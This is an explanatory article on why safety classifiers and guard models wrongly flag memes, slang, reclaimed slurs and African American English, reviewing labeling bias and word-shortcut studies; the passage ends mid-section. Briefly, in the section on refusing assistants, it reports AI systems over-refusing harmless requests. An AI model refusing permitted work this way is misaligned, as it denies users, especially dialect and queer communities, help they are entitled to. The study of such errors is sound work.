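# Why Safety Classifiers Flag Harmless Memes, Slang, Reclaimed Slurs and Dialect

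## How safety classifiers decide, and what they are asked to judge

A safety classifier is an automated system that decides whether text or an image breaks a safety or conduct rule. Social media companies run them on posts and comments. AI companies run them on users' prompts and their models' answers, and language model developers use them to discard web text before training. These systems often flag harmless content because it uses a shared cultural form, meaning a format or way of speaking that many people reuse, such as a meme format, a slang phrase, a reclaimed slur or a dialect. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of it a platform should tolerate.

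### Four harmless posts

A commuter who has just missed the last train posts a picture of a sad cartoon frog, with no text. Someone watching a talent show writes that one judge "threw shade" at another. A gay man greets his friends in a group chat with the f-slur. A woman describing her brother's new job writes, "He be working Saturdays."

The frog is a reaction image, a familiar picture that people post to express a feeling or response. *A Template Is All You Meme* (Bates, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that people first used much like an emoticon. The sad version, "Feels Bad Man", then became popular in its own right as an expression of sorrow or disappointment. Pepe also became a symbol of the alt-right, a far-right movement, so an outsider who knows only that association may read a political signal into a complaint about a train.

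Many such pictures are also meme templates, which are reusable images or layouts whose basic meaning stays the same while users change the text or details. In *Is This a Pigeon?*, a character misidentifies a butterfly. Users relabel the character and the butterfly to joke about someone misreading something because of limited knowledge or a fixed worldview. Bates and colleagues collected 5,220 templates from Know Your Meme, a catalog that its users write and review, and they note that even people familiar with memes may need to look up a template.

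To throw shade is to insult somebody slyly. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang that community members checked, places the phrase in drag performance, with historical ties to African American and Latine communities. Slang also changes quickly. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a growing gap between how children born since 2010 communicate and the safety mechanisms around them. The paper focuses mainly on harm that these systems miss, but a system with no knowledge of a phrase can also flag harmless uses of it.

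The greeting in the group chat is a reclaimed slur, which is a slur that members of the group it targeted use among themselves for pride or closeness. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that the same term can express in-group pride or can still attack the community that reclaimed it. "In-group" here means belonging to the community that a word, dialect or practice comes from.

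"He be working Saturdays" is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. Some papers call it AAVE or AAL. The uninflected "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he usually works on Saturdays. A reader who does not know the rule may take it for a botched "he is working".

An outsider needs different kinds of knowledge to understand these posts. A quick search explains the frog and the shade, while the AAE sentence requires a little knowledge of the dialect's grammar. To understand the greeting, the outsider has to know something about the people in the chat, because the same words from a stranger could be abuse.

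### Five kinds of system

The simplest safety classifier is a word blocklist. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one to companies that build AI applications. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, it blocks exact matches in prompts and responses, and customers can add up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each to the built-in profanity list. Such a filter checks only spelling. If the f-word is on the list, the filter treats an attack, a greeting between friends and a news report about the attack the same way, and it lets through an insult made of ordinary words.

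Much therefore depends on who wrote the list. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared two lists that developers have used to filter training data. They tested them on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. HateBase, a list of slurs, caught a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary associated with trans people. The Shutterstock list was also used to filter C4, a large training corpus, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier work showing that C4's blocklist disproportionately removes AAE.

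For pictures, the nearest equivalent is a matching bank, a store of images already judged to break the rules, which a platform uses to find and remove copies. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned the removal of a political cartoon and explained the company's procedure. A human reviewer picks out an image that breaks a rule, and for some policies a second reviewer must agree. Software then converts the image into a short string of data, called a hash, and stores it in a bank tied to that policy. The system can then compare the hash with new uploads or existing posts, and delete any match or cover it with a warning screen.

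The hash records how an image looks and carries no information about the conversation around it. In the simplified version described in *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, the software divides the picture into parts, writes a 1 or a 0 for each according to whether it is brighter or darker than average, and joins the digits up. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains that images of different things can therefore match if they look similar, while images of the same thing will not match if they look different. Versions of a meme template may share nearly all their pixels, so a harmless version could match a hateful one in the bank, depending on how much of the picture the new text covers and how close a match the operator requires.

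A trained toxicity classifier learns from examples instead of looking items up. People label a large number of comments, and the training software adjusts the model until its output resembles their labels. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, so 0.8 does not mean "twice as toxic as 0.4". Toxicity research has relied on Perspective for years, but the service will stop on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Discourse, which makes forum software, told its customers that Perspective's standard model, at the default setting, would flag a post telling a friend "I love you man" with a swear word in the middle, though the model for severe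 toxicity would not.

OpenAI's free moderation model, omni-moderation, belongs to the same family and covers images as well as text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training data that combine real-world material, expert labels and synthetic examples. The model returns scores in thirteen categories, seven of which, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide explains that an image sent without text scores 0 for hate, whatever it depicts. The sad frog would not be flagged for hate, and neither would a hateful picture without a caption. In the guide's example, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence with a score of 0.86, but its output doesn't distinguish a film from footage of a real battle.

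Newer systems tend to be guard models, language models trained to label prompts, answers or posts as safe or unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes the usual arrangement: the guard checks a user's prompt before the main model answers it, then checks the answer, sometimes token by token as the text appears. What comes back varies:

- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, returns "safe" or "unsafe" and one or more of fourteen hazard categories.
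- ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a written policy together with the text and returns the probability that the text violates it.
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
- Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on context or policy.

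Unlike a blocklist, a guard model can in principle weigh a whole passage. But it works only from the text its operator supplies, and its training influences what it flags. On web sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that 68.6% of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. In contrast, 75.1% of the "unsafe" verdicts from MD-Judge, an academic guard model, concerned toxicity and the representation of social groups. The difference plausibly reflects the harm categories each developer chose.

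The last of the five kinds, an assistant trained to refuse, needs no separate classifier. An assistant such as ChatGPT either answers a request or declines to carry it out. It usually has more context than the other four kinds, since it works from the whole conversation and the standing instructions of whoever deployed it. Those instructions can affect whether it refuses. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether audio models refuse requests that only sound harmful, runs the models under three settings: one asks for direct help, one asks the model to understand the request carefully before answering, and one demands strict ethical guidelines and polite refusals. Even with this context, the assistant cannot check who the user is. It also produces no score that an outsider could inspect or adjust, so a drag performer who wants help with a script full of reclaimed slurs learns the decision only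 from the reply.

These systems also define harmful speech differently, so whether a classifier misjudged the f-word greeting depends on which definition it was applying. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The friends would stay after reading the greeting but a stranger might leave, so the correct label depends on which reader is assumed. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers speech that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that in-group use of a reclaimed slur does neither, so a classifier that applied this definition faithfully would allow it. ShieldGemma's hate policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether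 the policy allows the reclaimed n-word.

### Counting the errors

A platform acts on a post when the post's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations as alternatives to deletion. A platform can also send borderline posts to a human moderator. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions.

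A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful content that it misses. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all content in a group or sample that is harmful. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, but the first is a fraction of all harmless posts and the second is a fraction of all flagged posts.

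When every item in a test set is harmless, the false-positive rate is the share that the classifier flags. The harmless slang examples in *SLAyiNG* are such a set. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity classifier built to clean the Dolma training corpus, first released in 2023, flagged 7.81% of them. HateBERT, a 2021 model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 31.16%.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate, and only a better classifier can reduce both at once. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Across all possible thresholds, Amazon Comprehend and Perspective separated toxic from harmless comments about equally well. But Amazon wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments and missed 8.1% of the toxic ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% and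 missed 20.9%. Most of that difference comes from the choice of threshold. Someone who knew how much harm each kind of error does could use that to set the threshold.

When harmful posts are rare, most of the posts a classifier flags can be harmless, even if it makes few mistakes on harmless posts. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts are harmful, a base rate of 1%, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 harmful posts and 19,800 harmless ones, so about 69% of the flagged posts are harmless.

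| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 divided by 28,800, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 98% of harmless posts. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 2% of them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If half of the million posts had been harmful, the same classifier would have made 450,000 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. Hartmann and colleagues, like many researchers, balanced their test data in this way. This is sensible for comparing services, but precision on such data reveals little about how often flags would be correct on an ordinary platform.

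Now suppose that one community writes 100,000 of the million posts, with the same 1% base rate, but the classifier's false-positive rate is 4% for its members instead of 2%. The classifier flags 3,960 of their 99,000 harmless posts, compared with 1,980 at the 2% rate. It still catches 900 of their 1,000 harmful posts, so precision within the community drops to about 19%, meaning that about four in five flags are mistakes. A member who writes 500 harmless posts a year can expect 20 wrong flags on average, compared with 10 for someone outside the community. Members who use the dialect or the slur most would probably get more.

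This would barely show on the platform's dashboard. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%, even though a community that writes a tenth of the posts receives 18% of the wrong flags. The platform would see the gap only if it broke down the errors by community, and many platforms do not know which community a post comes from.

All of these figures also depend on who decides which posts are harmless. For their study of web text, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. By contrast, Chance and Chang used the majority label for posts that at least five members of the relevant community had labeled. Different labelers could turn some false positives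 into correct flags, or the reverse, without any change to the classifier.

### Four views of the problem

Some argue that classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts because the people who label the training data mistake unfamiliar speech for hostile speech, and the classifiers learn the same mistake. Others argue that classifiers react to particular words and images regardless of how a post uses them. A third view is that the meaning of a reclaimed slur or an in-joke depends on who is speaking and to whom, so the post alone often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Defenders of current practice reply that any system strict enough to catch serious harm will remove some harmless posts, and that this can be acceptable.

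## The view that the error comes from the people who label the data

A classifier learns what counts as offensive only from its labels, and developers usually test it on other examples labeled by the same people. If those people mistake a dialect for hostility, a classifier that copies the mistake will still score well. On this view, the classifier works as designed, and a more capable model trained on the same labels would copy the error more exactly.

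Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE) on Twitter, and the founding study is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). It opens with two sentences scored by Perspective API, which was then trained on labels from crowd workers who knew nothing about the comments' authors. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although in AAE "his ass" can simply mean "him". *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, by Iftimie and Zinn (2025), still attributes the misclassification of ordinary AAE to annotation bias in the training datasets.

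### From keywords to labels

Abuse is rare on Twitter, so researchers search for keywords instead of labeling a random sample, which would contain little of it. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) searched for 1,000 terms from HateBase, a list of slurs, and had crowd workers in the United States sort a sample of the results into hate speech, offensive language and neither. At least three people judged each tweet, and the researchers asked them to consider the whole tweet and its likely context, however offensive a particular word might be. Of the 24,783 tweets, 19,190 (77%) were labeled offensive, 1,430 hate speech and only 4,163 neither.

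In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) argue that searching Twitter for HateBase terms skewed the sample before anyone labeled it. Some terms that are common among speakers of African American English (AAE) turn up on Twitter far more often than the rest of the list, so the dataset contains too much AAE. Two of the three researchers had helped build the dataset.

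Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tried to collect tweets that were closer to ordinary Twitter. They began with a random sample and added tweets that combined a HateBase term with negative sentiment. Five crowd workers labeled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or none of these. Davidson and colleagues report that 48% of the workers were in Venezuela and that Founta and colleagues did not consider whether the workers knew English well enough for the task.

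Neither dataset records what dialect a tweet is in. Sap and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). That paper matched tens of millions of geotagged tweets to census figures on the racial makeup of the surrounding neighborhood, and identified the words typical of each group's areas. The model uses only the words in a new tweet to estimate how likely it is to be AAE or "white-aligned" English. It therefore relies on neighborhood as a proxy for race, and on race as a proxy for dialect.

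The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.420 in the first dataset and with "abusive" at 0.355 in the second. (A value of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker: 0.141 for "hateful" in the second dataset and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the first. So the crowd workers were mostly treating AAE as rude rather than hateful.

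A correlation alone cannot show that the labelers were wrong, because the keyword search may have picked out AAE tweets that were ruder than average. A check in the study's appendix suggests that the way the tweets were collected contributed to the correlation. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.310 and 0.453 within the two datasets, but at only 0.056 in a random sample of tweets with location data. Some of that drop occurs because correlations shrink when few tweets are toxic or in AAE.

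### From labels to predictions

Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network, of a kind developers no longer use, on each dataset. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that the crowd had not labeled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such white-aligned tweets. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

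The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that the crowd had not labeled offensive, yet it was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible only if the crowd had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. Wrong flags can have been at most 5.7% of all the AAE tweets in the test, so tweets not labeled offensive can have made up at most about 12% of them. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served AAE speakers better than speakers of white-aligned English.

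These false positives also complicate the idea that the classifier faithfully copies the labelers, because the labelers had not marked these tweets as offensive. The classifier learned an association between AAE vocabulary and the offensive label, and applied it more widely than the labelers did. If the labelers also marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true false-positive rate would be even higher.

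The association carried over to new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The survey comparison does not depend on guessing dialect from words. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues stated this assumption but did not test it.

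### Telling labelers about the dialect

The best evidence for mislabeling comes from an experiment in the same study, which kept the tweets fixed and varied what the labelers knew. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and recruited three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers per group judged each tweet, answering whether it could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. The answers for AAE tweets were:

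| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

Workers given either kind of information were significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone, and the race information cut the number of "yes" answers by more than a quarter. Only the race information significantly affected whether workers said a tweet offended them personally. All three groups judged the same tweets, so differences in what Black and white users write cannot explain the result.

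However, besides the label, the workers got instructions saying that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, and the version about race included worked examples that marked such tweets as not toxic. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to appear prejudiced could have influenced the answers. They also did not retrain a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much relabeling would help. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) take the result to mean that "part of the problem" lies in annotation, but they argue that the deeper cause is judging harm by vocabulary and surface form.

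### Which labelers make the mistake

If the errors arise because outsiders label the data, Black labelers should on average find AAE less offensive than white labelers do. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, expected this difference but did not find it. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, including five in AAE that contained no swearing. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservative participants and those who valued tradition rated AAE as somewhat more offensive, but the effects were small, and the study again found no difference by race.

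This weakens the simple version of the view, in which a labeler's race predicts the error. It does less to weaken a version in which the labeler's knowledge of the dialect matters, because the researchers compared people by race and beliefs, not by whether they spoke AAE. Five posts is also a very small sample, and opinions of AAE vary among Black Americans.

In a 2019 audit, Davidson and colleagues examined five Twitter datasets that very different people had labeled. They trained the same simple classifier, based on counts of words and short phrases, on each dataset. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the dialect model aligned with Black neighborhoods ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users it aligned with white neighborhoods. The table gives the main results, with ratios calculated before rounding.

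| Who labeled the training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowd workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowd workers in the United States | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
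| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, nearly half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Crowd workers, nearly half in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The one significant exception was the label "racism" in the first dataset, which the classifier gave to 0.3% of white-aligned and 0.1% of black-aligned tweets. Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim, so the classifier was trained on few examples of anti-Black racism.

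Davidson and colleagues infer that activists may be prone to the same biases as academics and crowd workers. They may be right, in which case the error is hard to avoid by choosing better-informed labelers. But all five datasets also relied at least partly on keyword searches, so the gap they share could come from how researchers found the tweets instead of how people labeled them.

### How much of the gap is profanity

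One objection is that labelers might react to swearing in anyone's tweets. The dialect model works from words, and some of the words that mark a tweet as AAE are profane, so this reaction would produce the correlation with AAE even if labelers understood the dialect. The raw counts in the audit by Davidson and colleagues make this plausible. The variant of the n-word that ends in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%.

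They therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 57.8% of black-aligned and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. But it labeled more than 99% of the tweets in each group either hateful or offensive, so the word nearly determined whether a tweet was flagged, regardless of group. Among tweets with the b-word, however, the classifier trained on the data from Founta and colleagues was 2.7 times as likely to label black-aligned tweets as hate speech as white-aligned ones, a wider gap than in the full comparison.

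Sap and colleagues had tested the objection by removing all tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time, and recalculating the correlations. Nearly all of them remained. The exception was the weak correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the second dataset, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets containing the n-word. The test rules out a single word as the explanation, but not profanity as a whole, since every other swear word stays in.

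In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model, on the same two datasets and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely AAE. They replaced each swear word in roughly 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning. The share that the first classifier labeled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the second labeled abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%. The share that the second labeled "hate" fell the most proportionally, from 27.9% to 5.5%.

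So profanity explains much of the flagging, but a large part remained after the swear words were replaced. One classifier still labeled "Brittany dry butt" offensive, and the other labeled it abusive. The replacement was also imperfect, since only 78% of a sample of 50 rewritten tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. A cleaner replacement might have lowered the figures further.

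AAE grammar seemed to have little effect. Harris and colleagues compared tweets with four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be" of "He be working Saturdays", with the AAE tweets as a whole. The first classifier flagged 27.9% of the tweets in the group that includes habitual "be" as offensive, and 28.5% of all the AAE tweets. However, they had no Standard English versions of the tweets to compare, and a classifier that penalized AAE grammar in general might flag tweets with one feature of it no more often than other AAE tweets.

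Even if profanity plays a role, the labelers may still be at fault, because an outsider is likely to misjudge whether "his ass" is an insult or a pronoun. Whether they made an error also depends on what they were asked to label. Harris and colleagues describe the 2017 "offensive" category as covering any text with profanity, harmful or not. By that definition, a worker who marked "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive labeled it correctly, and the error would lie with whoever later treated the label as a reason to remove the tweet. But the dataset's builders had told workers not to decide by particular words, so the workers may not all have applied the same standard.

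### Evidence from newer models

More recent work tests whether models' judgments match those of people outside the dialect community. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, November 2025) studied emotion detection in tweets from the Los Angeles area. The researchers scored tweets by how many features of AAE each contained and had people label the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with much AAE, only Black labelers fluent in the dialect decided the correct answer. Measured against those answers, SpanEmo, a widely used emotion model, had a false-positive rate for anger of 25% on text with little AAE and 60% on text with much. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, made fewer such errors overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE.

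The study's labels are for emotion, not safety, and a tweet can be angry without breaking any rule. The study is relevant to safety classifiers because the misreading is similar. The four best-performing models mostly agreed more with outsiders than with AAE speakers, and the n-word influenced outsiders' labels more than AAE speakers' labels.

Yet the AAE speakers marked more anger than the outsiders did, and more of every other emotion except disgust, which the outsiders marked more often in tweets with much AAE. The outsiders' labels could explain why a model overpredicts disgust in AAE, but not why it overpredicts anger. The absolute rates also call for caution, because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present once SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low threshold that produces many false positives on any text. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three AAE speakers took part,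 and about a quarter of the high-AAE tweets rest on one person's judgment.

Language models also do some of the labeling now. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since had successors. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration in Standard English, then made an AAE version of each by applying a fixed list of features, such as habitual "be", dropped forms of "to be" and "gon'" for the future. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often than the Standard English ones, and the average increase across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points.

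The paired messages have the same content and differ only in dialect, so extra swearing cannot explain the gap. The test also supplies the Standard English comparison that Harris and colleagues lacked. However, the test is small, and Törnberg does not report how many of the models showed a statistically significant gap for toxicity. A developer who trained a classifier on these models' labels could pass on the bias without using any crowd workers. Törnberg attributes the bias to the dialect's low standing in the models' training text, which would mean the error began before any labeling.

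## The view that classifiers react to words rather than to how they are used

A classifier can learn to flag harmless posts even when people labeled its training data correctly. If a word appears mostly in harmful training examples, training raises the harm score of any text that contains it, whatever the text means. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. It could explain wrong flags on neutral mentions of minorities, quoted or reclaimed slurs, and violent-sounding slang.

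### A false shortcut from correct labels

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 correctly labeled comments, 2,000 of them toxic, from a forum where bullies use "gay" as an insult. The word appears in 90 of the 2,000 toxic comments (4.5%) and 10 of the 8,000 harmless ones (0.125%), so it is 36 times as common in toxic comments.

A simple word-counting classifier starts with the odds that any comment in the dataset is toxic, which are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. For each word in a new comment, it multiplies the odds by how many times as common that word is in toxic comments as in harmless ones. Suppose the first three words of "My brother is gay" are equally common in both, so they leave the odds unchanged. "Gay" is 36 times as common in toxic comments, so the odds become 0.25 × 36 = 9, which is a probability of 90%. If "tall" is equally common in both, "My brother is tall" stays at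 the starting probability of 20%. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags only the first sentence.

A neural network weighs words in combination, so it could learn to separate the insults from the rest. But this dataset provides little training signal for doing so, because flagging every comment that contains "gay" produces only ten errors in 10,000. Learning the difference perfectly would add 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Testing on more comments from the same forum would not expose the problem either, because the classifier would correctly label 90% of the comments with the word even though it flagged every harmless one.

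Adding more harmless examples would help. With another 350 harmless comments containing "gay", only 90 of the 450 comments with the word would be toxic, and the score of "My brother is gay" would fall to 20%. Relabeling the existing comments would change nothing, because their labels are all correct.

Real datasets can be just as lopsided. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, for neutral words that refer to minority groups. People had labeled 85% of the sentences containing these words as hate speech, and 97% of those containing a word for Muslims.

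### The first tests

Dixon, Li and colleagues described the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), a paper from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic simply because they named an identity. To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with different identity terms, producing about 77,000 short examples, half of them toxic. They then added harmless text containing the terms that were disproportionately common in toxic comments and retrained the classifier. This reduced the bias without lowering the classifier's overall quality.

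Identity terms are an easy case, because almost any sentence that only names a group is harmless. *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), covers harder cases. It is a set of short posts that each test one ability of a classifier, and some are harmless posts that use the same words as hateful ones. These include reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which quotes or refers to a hateful statement to oppose it. A classifier that reacts to words will flag a post that says "Nobody should call you a [slur]" as well as the post that used the slur.

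Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective had fewer kinds of failure on HateCheck than the academic models, but still had serious trouble with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. It sometimes over-flagged harmless posts about particular groups, but without a systematic bias against any of them. HateCheck did not cover dialects and included little hate that avoids explicit language. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues used it to test only one other commercial service, SiftNinja.

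### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services still had these problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation model and Perspective. The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts, many with explicit slurs. The hate in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen is mostly implicit, and software generated much of ToxiGen. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmless texts the service wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful or toxic texts it missed.

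| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

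(OpenAI's 33.2% for ToxiGen does not fit the 70.3% accuracy that the study also reports. On balanced data, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

One would expect this pattern from systems that react to words. Every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where harmless and hateful posts share much of their vocabulary. Every service also missed more of the hate in the two implicit datasets than in HateXplain, because implicit hate often lacks the usual words. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones.

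Jigsaw's own tests would not have revealed this. Jigsaw reports in its documentation that Perspective separates toxic from harmless comments with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets they tested.

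Results also varied by the group a text was about. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+ people, with AUCs of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.86, and almost as badly on comments about Black people. Their AUCs for comments about women were 0.95, 0.79 and 0.94. Microsoft did worst on comments about Black people (0.58), and Google scored below chance on comments about disabled people (0.45). Google's false-positive rates on ToxiGen were the most extreme, reaching 99% for some groups. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google flagged 385.

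These group figures may differ simply because the comments about one group are harder to judge than those about another. The ranking also changes with the dataset. Amazon and OpenAI, for example, did better on HateXplain's posts about LGBTQIA+ people than on its posts about any other group. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test that changed only the identity term.

### Swapping one word

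They paired each of 34 terms for minority groups with a term for the corresponding majority, so that "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great". This gave them 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain. If a service scored the minority version higher, the difference was due to the term alone.

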